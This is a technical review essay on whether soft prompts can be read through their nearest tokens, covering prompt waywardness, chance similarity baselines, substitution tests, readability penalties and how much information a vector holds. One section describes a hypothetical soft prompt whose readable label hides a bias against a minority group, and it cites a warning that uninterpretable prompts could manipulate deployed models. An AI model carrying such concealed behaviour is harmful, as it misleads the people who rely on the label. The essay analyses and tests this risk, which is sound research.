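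Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2 with the 30 random sentences, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, between 0.5% and 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Khashabi and colleagues chose among three values of γ to keep the overlap above 98%. They take the trend as evidence that deeper models are more wayward. But larger versions of GPT-2 have wider vectors as well as more layers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width. All four results also come from a single task.

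Khashabi and colleagues wrote correct descriptions of the tasks and repeated the experiment with them. The relative loss averaged 1.6% for prompts kept close to these descriptions, about the same as the 1.4% for prompts kept close to unrelated texts. If nearest tokens had to reflect what a prompt does, the prompts close to correct descriptions should have worked better.

That comparison only measures the penalty's effect on accuracy, because the unpenalised prompts also started from the true descriptions. The accuracy of the penalised prompts is more direct evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Averaged over the five tasks, it was 81.1% near true descriptions and 80.7% near unrelated texts. The gap was larger on some tasks, with prompts near true descriptions scoring 3.1 points higher on AGNews and 3.6 points lower on Subj. These differences may come from the particular wording,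 since there were far fewer true descriptions than unrelated texts.

The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues shows that a soft prompt trained to stay near a true description of the task works no better than one trained to stay near an unrelated text. Their conclusion that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved" goes too far, because the model couldn't solve the task if the trained vectors didn't relate to it.

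### What the proof covers

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness by noting that infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, and claiming that the layers above the input are powerful enough to produce very different behaviour from those vectors.

They prove the geometric part from the rule that applied to the "bark" experiment. By the triangle inequality, a token remains the nearest one to a vector as long as the vector's distance from it is within half the distance from that token to its closest neighbour. The vectors that meet this condition form a ball, which contains infinitely many points. For a prompt of several tokens, the same holds at each position.

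They state this result for every metric, which is any distance measure that is never negative, is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. That is slightly too broad, because one valid metric puts every pair of different points at a distance of 1, so the only point within ½ of "bark" is "bark" itself. The proof works for Euclidean distance.

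A more relevant gap is that Khashabi and colleagues define the nearest token by dot product, which isn't a metric. A footnote sets non-metric measures aside as unusual cases. The cones fill most of this gap, because a token that is nearest to p by dot product is also nearest to every positive multiple of p. Each token is therefore nearest to either infinitely many vectors or, like "grey", none apart from ties. Grivas and colleagues' results suggest that tokens like "grey" are unlikely to matter for GPT-2.

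According to a further proposition, almost every way of assigning vectors to tokens, whether or not it uses distance, gives each token infinitely many vectors. The proof is weak because it relies on the false premise that two collections with equally many members are equally probable. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 has as many points as the interval from 0 to 2 but is half as long, so a point picked uniformly from the longer interval has only a one-half chance of landing in the shorter one. The proposition also adds little, since nobody reads soft prompts with a randomly chosen assignment.

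Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about the layers is an intuition. They cite earlier work showing that deeper networks can represent more complicated functions of their inputs. But an infinite number of vectors doesn't guarantee varied behaviour, because a model whose output didn't depend on its prompt would respond identically to all of them.

They also write that prompts are extremely powerful however narrow the regions are, which can't be literally true. A transformer's output is continuous, so if the regions were small enough, every vector in a region would have nearly the same effect. The region's width matters relative to the distance over which the model's output changes. The experiments, rather than the proof, show evidence that GPT-2's regions are wide enough.

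### A misleading label on a soft prompt

Khashabi and colleagues describe how waywardness could hide harmful behaviour. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants' résumés by merit. To reassure customers, it shows them the prompt's nearest tokens, which read as a fair description of the task. But the prompt ranks members of a minority group lower, whether or not the company intended this. Customers try it on a few résumés, but none are from that group, so they don't notice.

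The experiments show that the text in such a case could be almost anything. They don't include a prompt that treats most cases correctly and a few unfairly, so that part of the scenario is an extrapolation. In principle, a customer could give the model the nearest tokens as ordinary text and compare the resulting ranking with the one the soft prompt produces. A large difference would show that the text doesn't fully describe the prompt, but not what the prompt does instead. A soft prompt trained in good faith could also produce a different ranking from its nearest tokens, because training may have improved it in ways the tokens don't capture.

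### Searching for readable prompts through vectors

Waywardness also affects attempts to find good written prompts automatically. Choosing words by trial and error is slow, so it is tempting to optimise a vector p with gradient descent and read the result as text. Khashabi and colleagues consider a search that maximises

P(data | p) × P(token(p))

The first factor is high when the vectors lead the model to the correct answers, and the second is high when the vectors' nearest tokens form fluent text. Both can be high even if the text has nothing to do with the task, because the model's answers come from the vectors rather than the text. Khashabi and colleagues call such solutions degenerate.

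Searching over word probabilities has the same problem. A mixture of 60% "hot" and 40% "cold" corresponds to a point between the two token vectors, so this is still a search through embedding space. Khashabi and colleagues also apply the argument to questions. Gradient descent on a question meant to make a model answer "Joe Biden" may find an input that produces that answer but doesn't read as a question about him. They expect gradients to be more useful under tight restrictions, such as allowing "blue" to change only into the name of another colour.

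*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) addresses part of the problem by measuring the task loss on real tokens. At each step, its method finds the token vectors P′ nearest to the current vectors P and computes the gradient of the loss at P′. It then applies this gradient to P, which accumulates small changes until they are large enough to change the nearest token. The model only receives the nearest tokens, so a vector can't score well if its nearest token is useless.

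This ensures that the score belongs to the text, but the text can still be gibberish. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, added interpretability goals to this method and to another prompt optimiser, RLPrompt, and tested them on GPT-2. They found that more interpretable prompts performed worse, and they saw odd behaviour when optimising for a proxy for interpretability. They call the trade-off fundamental, but experiments on GPT-2 can't establish that it holds for newer models.

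### Existence and frequency

Later work often cites *Prompt Waywardness*, by Khashabi and colleagues, for more than it shows. Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, write that it found nearest-token readings to be "often misleading". *Prompt Waywardness* measured how well an optimiser can find misleading prompts when the loss rewards staying near a chosen text, not how often ordinary prompt tuning produces them. It remarks that ordinary soft prompts seem to have irrelevant nearest tokens, but gives no count. Lester and colleagues, who trained prompts without a target text, found some related words among the nearest tokens.

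The existence result still matters for anyone who wants to rely on the nearest tokens alone. If a working prompt's nearest tokens can spell out almost any text, that text can't prove what the prompt does. It may be useful evidence, though, if misleading cases are rare and nobody has produced one deliberately.

Hou and colleagues' mathematics prompts come closer to ordinary training, because nothing in the method held the vectors near their original tokens, yet those tokens remained the nearest. But "reason step by step" is at least relevant to mathematics, so the prompts aren't fully wayward.

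Other evidence suggests that a trained vector's nearest neighbours can reflect what it does. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains soft prompts for models that process both images and text. In one test, it removes an object's name from the request, so the trained vectors have to stand in for it. The image patches nearest to those vectors then show the object. When the name stays in the request, the vectors no longer match the object and act more like general instructions. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch preserved most of the improvement from training.

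## What the nearest words reveal about trained soft prompts

Soft prompts trained without a target text are a better guide to what the nearest words usually reveal. Some of these words are clearly related to the task, but more often they are the words the vectors started from. A model given the nearest words instead of the soft prompt loses most or all of the benefit of training.

### Related words in T5's prompts

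Lester and colleagues looked up the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each vector in their trained prompts for T5. These tokens were usually related. One vector's neighbours included "Technology", "technology" and "technologies", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space didn't have such coherent neighbours, so Lester and colleagues concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

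The vectors may have inherited these neighbours from their starting tokens. In the standard set-up, a few of the 100 vectors start on the task's possible answers and the rest start on common tokens. A vector that is still close to "entirely" at the end of training has the neighbours of "entirely", even if training made no use of that word. The comparison with random vectors can't rule this out, because random vectors never started on a token. A better test would compare each trained vector's neighbours with those of its starting token.

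Some of the answer words that Lester and colleagues found near trained vectors can't have been inherited from the starting values. When a vector started on an answer, that answer often stayed among its nearest neighbours, which inheritance could explain. But answers also appeared near vectors that had started as random numbers, often near several of them at once, so training must have moved those vectors towards the answers. In T5-XXL, a random starting vector has a length of about 18.5 (√(4,096/12)), and a learning rate of 0.3 allows a single step of up to about 19 (0.3 × √4,096). After 30,000 steps, almost nothing of the starting direction may remain.

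The prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their nearest words. About 20% of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science, and Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may prepare the model for that subject, though they say this needs more investigation. It would be useful to check whether prompts for other tasks have the same words nearby, since "technology" is a common token and many of the vectors started on common tokens.

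The nearest words made little sense when read in order. In long prompts, several vectors often had the same nearest words. Lester and colleagues attribute this either to spare capacity or to the model's difficulty in tying information to a particular position. At best, the nearest words indicate the possible answers and perhaps a common subject, but they don't form an instruction that a person could follow.

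In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions of embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with text may mislead. A vector in one of these regions still has a nearest token, however far away it is. A list of nearest words therefore means little without their similarities to the vector. Bailey and colleagues also warned that someone could use prompts that nobody can interpret to manipulate a deployed model.

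### How similar the nearest word is by chance

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* lists the nearest words for a soft prompt that makes a model's answers more concise. They are "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character for "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became". Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 to the soft prompt.

The model is Gemma 3 4B from Google, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and vectors of width 2,560. If the tokens pointed in random directions, their cosine similarities to any given vector would follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2,560, or about 0.02. Most would be tiny, but the largest of 262,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 4.6 standard deviations above the average. The highest similarity expected by chance is therefore

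4.6 / √2,560 ≈ 0.09

"London" is about as similar to the trained vector as the best match would be if the vector were unrelated to any word. By the same calculation, the fourth-best match would have a similarity of about 0.083, so chance would also produce a near tie among the top four.

This is only a rough guide because real tokens don't point in random directions. Related tokens point in similar directions, which leaves fewer independent draws and lowers the expected maximum similarity. An offset shared by the whole vocabulary can also shift every similarity up or down. Measuring how close random vectors come to their nearest tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a more accurate figure. This prompt does make answers shorter, so a vector can affect the model even when its similarity to the nearest token is no higher than chance.

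A much higher similarity can be just as uninformative. In a small experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, four soft prompts of ten vectors each made a 2-billion-weight Qwen model add or multiply the numbers in a list. Each operation had one prompt for one-digit numbers and one for two-digit numbers, and the model gave the exact answer in 86% to 100% of tests. The same rare musical symbol was the nearest token to all 40 vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to 0.82. This is far above chance, but the shared symbol can't distinguish an addition prompt from a multiplication prompt.

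The symbol may be an under-trained token. In models that use one embedding table for input and output, these tokens tend to share a direction. If the vectors started near that direction and training moved them only a little, one of these tokens would remain the nearest whatever the prompt did. Before interpreting a nearest word, it therefore helps to check that it is closer than chance would predict and that prompts for other tasks have different nearest words.

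### Why the starting word stays nearest

Zhang and colleagues trained their soft prompts to reproduce the benefits of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. They took pairs of models from before and after this training, called the student and the teacher. A prompt of 256 vectors then had to make the frozen student answer like the teacher. In 22 of 23 tests on mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the teacher's improvement. (They chose the best version of each prompt using the same tests, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.)

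In each of the six models whose trained vectors were compared with the vocabulary, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one. In five of the six, however, the median cosine similarity to that token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34. The starting tokens were sampled at random from the vocabulary, so a list of a prompt's nearest words would mostly repeat that random sample.

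A vector at a cosine similarity of 0.3 to its starting token has turned by almost 73 degrees, but it can still keep that token as its nearest quite easily. Let s be the direction of the starting token and r a direction at right angles to it. The trained vector then points along

0.3 s + 0.95 r

If r has no particular connection with the vocabulary, the other tokens can match it only by chance. With 150,000 tokens of width 4,096, the best chance match would have a similarity of about 0.07. Tokens related to the starting one would be closer because they share part of s, but even a token with a similarity of 0.8 to the starting token would reach only about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, give or take 0.01. For another token to replace the starting one as the nearest, training would have to move the vector towards that token in particular.

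The starting token accounts for only 9% of the trained vector's squared length, but it alone determines the nearest word. The whole starting vector may even still be present, because adding a movement at right angles to it and 3.2 times as long would give exactly this similarity.

These figures also fit the finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts lie apart from text. If a trained vector and its starting token both have length L, a similarity of 0.3 puts them 1.18L apart, while two real tokens of the same length with a similarity of 0.5 are only L apart. A soft-prompt vector can therefore be further from its nearest word than related words are from each other.

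The vectors' movements during training may be more informative than the trained vectors themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that the movements of a prompt's 256 vectors varied in effectively 44 to 157 independent directions, fewer than in shuffled or random versions, so the vectors had moved partly together. Nearest-token projection can't show this, because it is applied to one vector at a time and includes the starting point. Subtracting the starting vectors and looking for tokens along the shared directions would be a better search. Pena did something similar with the "bark" sentence and found "neigh", although "bark" was still the nearest token.

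Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of a mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Two vectors recovered 51% of the teacher's improvement, 32 recovered 90%, 256 recovered 93% and 512 recovered 88%. This supports the suggestion that long prompts have spare capacity, so many of the 256 nearest words may belong to vectors the model could do without.

### A turn of less than three degrees

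GPT-OSS was the exception among the six models. Its trained vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens, an angle of about 2.6 degrees. If their lengths stayed the same, each vector moved

√(2 − 2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5% of its length. Over all 256 vectors, the combined movement would be only 0.045 × √256 ≈ 0.72 times the length of one vector. Replacing one of the 256 starting tokens with an unrelated token would move the input about 1.41 times that length. By Euclidean distance, the trained prompt would then be closer to its random starting text than the same text with one word changed.

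However, Zhang and colleagues don't report the vectors' lengths. A vector that doubled in length could have the same similarity of 0.999, even though it would have moved by more than its original length.

Vector length might also explain why GPT-OSS differs from the other models, since the same movement turns a long vector less than a short one. If the vectors in all six models had moved equally far at right angles to their starting tokens, those of GPT-OSS would have to be about 70 times as long as the others. This is possible, because Luisto's average vector lengths for older models range from 1.4 to 457. Different training settings could also have contributed.

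The prompt had a large effect on the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues gave the teacher 100 mathematics questions, two answers each, and had the student read those answers with and without the prompt. At every position, they measured the KL divergence from the teacher's prediction for the next token to the student's. They then calculated the share of the gap that the prompt had closed:

G = 1 − D(teacher ‖ student with prompt) / D(teacher ‖ student)

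The average divergence fell from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. On answers the student wrote itself, the figure was 86.5%. Written instructions were also tried in the same position.

| What the student received | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| The same prompt after 40 training steps | 78% |
| The same prompt before training | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
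| Longer instruction that also asks for a second method and unusual cases | 1.6% |
| Instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| The model's "high" setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The instructions to check results were a reasonable summary of what the soft prompt does. The soft prompt raised the probability of "?", "But" and "Check" the most, and made "So", "Thus" and paragraph breaks less likely. With it, the student tended to question a result before moving on, as the teacher does. But telling the student to check its work closed no more of the gap than 256 random tokens did, and only about one percentage point more than the neutral instruction.

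Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message people can put into words. Three short instructions can't establish this, because a longer text or a set of worked examples might do better. But the comparison does show that an accurate description of a prompt's effect can fail to reproduce that effect. Zhang and colleagues worked out the description from the model's predictions, without using the nearest words.

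Another experiment helps to explain why one word per vector is a poor summary of a soft prompt. Zhang and colleagues restricted which positions could attend to the prompt and measured how much of its improvement remained. The figure was 80% when only the answer tokens could attend to it, 33% when only the input tokens, including those of the question, could do so, and about 1% when all attention to it was blocked. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so the two routes partly overlap. Still, most of the effect comes from the model attending directly to the prompt as it generates an answer, and much less comes from changes in how the model processes the question.

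The answer tokens also don't all take the same information from the prompt. In one test, Zhang and colleagues let only the answer tokens attend to the prompt and, at layer 5, replaced what each token had drawn from it with the average across those tokens. The share that remained fell from 80% to 28%. A vector's contribution therefore depends on which position attends to it, although its nearest word is the same for every position. These results come from a single prompt and have no confidence intervals, so only the large differences are reliable.

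### Putting the nearest words in the prompt's place

We can test a reading directly by giving the model the nearest words as ordinary text. Patel and colleagues call a soft prompt faithful if its nearest tokens capture what it does. They propose three measures: the distance between the vectors and their nearest tokens, the difference between the model's outputs when given each, and the difference in task performance. These measures can diverge widely. The GPT-OSS prompt's vectors, for example, point almost exactly towards their nearest tokens but have a very different effect from those tokens.

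If each vector's nearest token is still the one it started from, replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens restores the untrained prompt and removes everything gained in training. For GPT-OSS, this would reduce the share of the gap closed from 86.8% to about 2%. For the small mathematics model in Hou and colleagues' experiments, it would undo the whole 44-point gain.

Patel and colleagues state that soft prompts lose their whole advantage when they are replaced with their nearest tokens, but they give no figures. They suggest that the replacement discards a lot of information because tokens are so sparse in embedding space that a soft-prompt vector is probably far from all of them. Distance may matter in their case, but the GPT-OSS result suggests that the loss can be almost total even when the angle to the nearest token is tiny.

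Their soft prompts for BoolQ, trained with the small version of T5, may also have contained little information about the task that could be lost. The best soft prompt scored 62%, and the model without a prompt scored 38%. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so a model would score 62% by always answering "yes" and 38% by always answering "no". The soft prompt may therefore have done nothing except switch the model's usual answer from "no" to "yes".

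The nearest words are consistent with that. Patel and colleagues print the nearest tokens of five soft prompts for BoolQ, each with 100 vectors, and describe such readings as gibberish. The tokens don't form meaningful text, but "yes" appears nine times in the first prompt and repeatedly in the other four. Lester and colleagues similarly found answer words near several vectors at once. Many of the remaining tokens are Romanian, a language that T5's vocabulary covers. The Romanian word for "washed" appears in all five prompts, though it is unlikely to be related to yes-or-no questions. Like the musical symbol in the arithmetic experiment, it may be a rare token that is nearest to many different vectors.

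*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* seems to report the opposite result. Its soft prompts, trained on ten labelled examples, help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialised pictures. Each prompt has one to three vectors, which start from the token for a single space and sit between the image and the written request. According to the main text, replacing these vectors with the nearest text tokens or image patches preserves most of the improvement, but in the detailed results it preserves much less. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the model's boxes match the labelled objects.

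| Image collection | No soft prompt | Trained soft prompt | Nearest text tokens | Nearest image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aerial-airport | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| actions | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| all-elements | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| defect-detection | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| dentalai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| flir-camera-objects | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| lacrosse-object-detection | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
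| new-defects-in-wood | 5.9 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| wb-prova | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 8.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

The nearest text tokens beat the model without a soft prompt on six of the nine collections, and on those six they kept about a third of the trained soft prompt's improvement. Over all nine, they kept about a quarter. Image patches did worse. Their average was below that of the model without a soft prompt, and on three collections the model produced no usable boxes with them.

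Even the quarter may not come from training. According to the same study, the text token nearest to a trained vector is usually still the space it started from. In those cases, the test compares a request without a soft prompt to the same request with one to three extra spaces. The study describes a space as leaving the request's meaning unchanged, but with the nearest text tokens the average score was 1.0 higher and the wb-prova score was 2.5 lower. Either some of the nearest tokens weren't spaces, or a few extra spaces affect this model's score. Scoring the untrained prompts, which consist entirely of spaces, would show which.

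The improvement from training is also unstable. Three training runs of the lacrosse prompt, each with a different random seed, scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. The last two scores are below the 14.2 that the model reached without a prompt, so those runs produced no improvement that the nearest words could have preserved. Scoring the same trained prompt repeatedly gave nearly the same result, so the variation comes from training.

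The two studies therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. The nearest words retain none of the soft prompt's effect in one study and a quarter to a third of it in the other. The remaining difference may come from the number and kind of words that replace the vectors. Patel and colleagues used up to 100 vectors, whose nearest tokens form a long string of unrelated words that could easily confuse a small model. The object-finding prompts become at most three tokens, often just spaces, which are unlikely to do much harm. Neither study shows that the nearest words explain most of what a soft prompt does.

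In the object-finding study's test without the object's name, only the nearest image patches showed the object. The nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting ones, so someone who looked only at words would have missed what the vectors had learned. The substitution test doesn't address this case because its prompts were trained with the object's name in the request, so their vectors didn't have to replace the name.

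### Training prompts to be readable

If a soft prompt's nearest words explain so little, one could make readability part of the training goal. Patel and colleagues measured readability by perplexity under GPT-2 XL, treating lower values as more readable. For BoolQ, they report values of about 2.5 to 2.8 for natural text and 5.6 to 6.2 for the nearest tokens of soft prompts. These values are so low that they are probably logarithms of perplexity. If so, GPT-2 XL assigns tokens in the soft-prompt readings about 23 to 36 times less probability, on average, than tokens in natural text.

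Patel and colleagues first tried the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. It reached only 38% on BoolQ, the same as no prompt, so they didn't add a readability goal to it. They used RLPrompt instead, which trains a small network to write prompts from real tokens and rewards it when the prompts work. They added a perplexity penalty to this reward and tested the result on SST-2, the film-review task.

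| Prompt length | Reward | Accuracy | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| 5 tokens | accuracy with a small perplexity penalty | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| 5 tokens | perplexity only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |
| 15 tokens | accuracy only | 78% | unrelated technical words |
| 15 tokens | accuracy with a small perplexity penalty | 69% | mostly "Site" and "Manager", repeated |
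| 15 tokens | perplexity only | 50% | mostly "Info", repeated |

The small penalty lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points, which Patel and colleagues present as a trade-off between readability and performance. The rows with 50% add little evidence for that trade-off, because the network wasn't rewarded for writing prompts that work. The examples also show that the penalty didn't make the prompts much more readable. Repeating "Manager" many times lowers perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict, but it doesn't give a person any idea of the task.

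In the better prompts, "profoundly" and "absolutely" may make more sense than they seem to, because they fit naturally before "good" or "terrible" if the model gives its verdict directly after the prompt. The other four words in each prompt have no obvious connection with film reviews.

The trade-off was milder in a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in a different style without changing their content. A moderate penalty lowered the content score by about 10%. It replaced nonsense tokens such as "Ggrated" with ordinary words such as "description", although the prompts still didn't form meaningful phrases. With a stronger penalty, the network reduced perplexity but made no progress on the task. The loss in performance from making prompts more readable therefore depends on the task and the weight of the penalty.

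Patel and colleagues suggest that the results may be unreadable because perplexity is a poor measure of readability, or because soft prompts have no meaningful interpretation as prompts. The repeated words support the first explanation. The RLPrompt experiments can't test the second, because RLPrompt generates real tokens and never produces a soft prompt.

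## What an input vector can carry that a written instruction does not

Zhang and colleagues tried written instructions in place of their soft prompt, and none closed more than 2.1% of the gap to the teacher. Better wording might have closed more, or it may be that no wording of reasonable length can do what the vectors do. One vector can hold far more information than one token, so some vectors may have no short translation. But much of what a vector can do is also easy to put into words.

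### How many choices a vector offers

Picking one token from a vocabulary of V tokens conveys log₂ V bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 131,072 tokens, that is 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, so one position can hold about as much information as 3,855 tokens of text.

In mathematics, a real number can have infinitely many digits, so a single number could encode a whole library, but a computer has to round it. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so 1.003 becomes 1. A difference that remains after rounding is still useless if it barely changes the model's output.

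Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, derive a limit from the model's sensitivity. Let L be a number such that moving the input by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Lδ. If two outputs count as different only when they are more than ε apart, prompts within ε/L of each other are interchangeable. A vector of width d and length at most r then has at most about (3Lr/ε)ᵈ distinguishable positions, which is worth

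d log₂(3Lr/ε) bits

If 3Lr/ε were 1,000, a vector of 4,096 numbers could carry at most about 40,800 bits. Doubling the model's sensitivity, L, would add one bit per number. This limit can be very loose for deep networks, because sensitivity can multiply from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers could double the size of a movement, L alone would contribute 32 bits per number, twice what the 16-bit format holds.

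A prompt of p vectors has p times as much room as a single vector, so the number of question-and-answer pairs a model can learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Meyer and colleagues also prove a cap that holds for prompts of any length. They present it as a reason why models handle long texts badly, but the cap is too high to explain that. Its main term, (2Lr)ᵈ, already allows about 10¹²³³ pairs when 2Lr = 2 and d = 4,096.

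### A long passage in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this room real models can use. For each text, they put a single trainable vector in front of the text, started it from random numbers, and optimised it until the frozen model predicted every token or 5,000 steps had passed. They tested 14 models with up to 8 billion weights on passages from old books and on strings of random words. They also tested some of the models on fan fiction too recent to have been in the training data, and the results were nearly the same as for the books.

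| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book passage, in tokens | Longest random text, in tokens | Information gained on books, in bits | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

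The information gained is how much the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was similar for books (4,866 bits) and random words (4,541 bits). Book passages could be twice as long as the random sequences because the model can predict much of a book without the vector. More vectors hold more text, as Meyer and colleagues' limit allows. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors, 14 times as many as with one.

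Even the largest model used only about 7% of the 65,536 bits. The vector also takes up slightly more space on disk than the passage.

In these tests, the model predicted each token from the correct preceding tokens, so an early error couldn't spoil the rest. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) repeats the test at 1,568 tokens and reports 99.96% accuracy, or less than one wrong token per passage. When the model had to continue from its own output, accuracy averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. That is almost the widest spread possible around that average, so most passages must have come out either nearly perfect or nearly all wrong. One vector can't reliably make the model recite 1,568 tokens, at least with this training method. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a stricter method, which trains the vector until the model writes out the exact text or training reaches a set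 limit.

Finding the nearest token helps little in reading such a vector, because a token's identity carries only 17 bits and the passage took thousands. Comparing the vector with others also helps little. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starts. Two vectors for the same text were often no more similar than vectors for different texts, and their cosine similarity was almost never above 0.8. *Progressive Cramming* reports that even vectors with the same starting point ended up nearly at right angles when trained with different learning rates.

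Kuratov and colleagues also tried points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text, and found errors on every line they examined. This doesn't refute Pena's conjecture that the inputs that work for a given target are all connected, because a curved path might still connect them.

The reliable way to read one of these vectors is to give it to the model and look at the text the model generates. This works because the vector's only purpose is to produce one text. A soft prompt for a task, however, has to work with many different questions, so no single output shows everything it does.

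There are about 2¹⁶⁶¹ possible lists of 100 random words from a stock of 100,000, but only about 2⁸⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens. A model that always picks its most probable token gives one continuation for each prompt, so 50-token prompts can produce almost none of the lists. A typical list needs a prompt of about 98 tokens or more. If one vector can store nearly any such list, as the samples suggest, then nearly all of these vectors have no short written equivalent, though a prompt that includes the full list and asks the model to repeat it is a long one.

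### Vectors as lookup tables

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that one vector can select among exponentially more outputs than one token. They designed a transformer by hand, with a vocabulary of V tokens, that writes N tokens in response to its prompt. If the prompt is a single token, there are V possible prompts and so at most V outputs. A vector of N numbers can produce all Vᴺ. To get the output Y₁ … Y_N, with the tokens numbered from 1 to V, the vector has to be

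s = ( (Y₁ − 1)/V, …, (Y_N − 1)/V )

With four tokens in the vocabulary, the vector (0.5, 0, 0.75) produces the output 3, 1, 4. At each step, the network looks up the number for the current position and converts it back into a token.

A similar construction works for answering questions. If every question and every answer is one token from a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⱽ ways to assign answers to questions, or 256 when V is 4. In that case, a one-token prompt can select only four of these assignments, whereas a vector with one number for each possible question can select any of them. But with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the vector would need 131,072 numbers, many times the width of the models Kuratov and colleagues tested.

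These constructions reach outputs that no written prompt of the same length can reach. They don't show that longer prompts can't reach them, since there are also Vᴺ sequences of N tokens. Petrov and colleagues tested the difference on a real model, LLaMA-7B. They got 24,426 different completions by using each of its 32,000 tokens as the prompt, and at least 46,812 by varying a single vector.

Soft prompts can control even an untrained network. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Each prompt vector encodes a point and the function's value there. To estimate the function at a new point, the network averages these values, giving the most weight to those from the closest points.

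In the simplest version of this construction, for a function of one variable with a limited slope, reducing the squared error 100-fold takes about 1,000 times as many vectors, and they may have to be 100 times as long. An untrained network has no knowledge of language, so the prompt can't work through the meanings of words, but we can describe the prompt exactly as a table of examples.

Earlier proofs of this kind, such as the one in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), needed specially chosen weights. That paper also identifies tasks that weaker transformers can't learn from a prompt. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one such construction would need a prompt size of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise just two input-output pairs. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), points out that training may not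 find a suitable prompt even if one exists.

### What a prompt can't do to attention

In a model with ordinary trained weights, the attention mechanism restricts what a prompt can do. Suppose a position gives attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three words, and a prompt vector in front of them takes 0.4 of the total. The three weights shrink to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12, but their ratio is still 5:3:2. The ratio stays the same because the prompt only adds a term to the softmax denominator and doesn't change the match between the position's query and each word's key.

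Let a be the prompt's share of the attention, s the prompt vector, and W the matrix that produces the values. Petrov and colleagues show that

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a W s

The text can change a, and so how strongly the prompt pulls on the output, but the prompt always pulls towards the same vector, W s. With several prompt vectors, the direction of the pull can vary too, because the text can also affect how attention divides among them. Petrov and colleagues found that this division hardly changed with the input. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-OSS prompt, by contrast, much of the effect came from differences in what each answer token drew from the prompt.

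The formula applies to a single attention head and assumes that the words enter the layer with the same vectors as before. For a soft prompt, this is usually true only at the first layer. It can fail even there if the model adds position vectors, because the prompt moves the text to later positions. By the second layer, the words' vectors already contain information from the prompt, so the attention between them can change. Petrov and colleagues work this out for a simplified network without feed-forward parts or normalisation. In that network, the prompt can make a particular word receive more or less attention, but it can't give the second layer a new rule for which words belong together.

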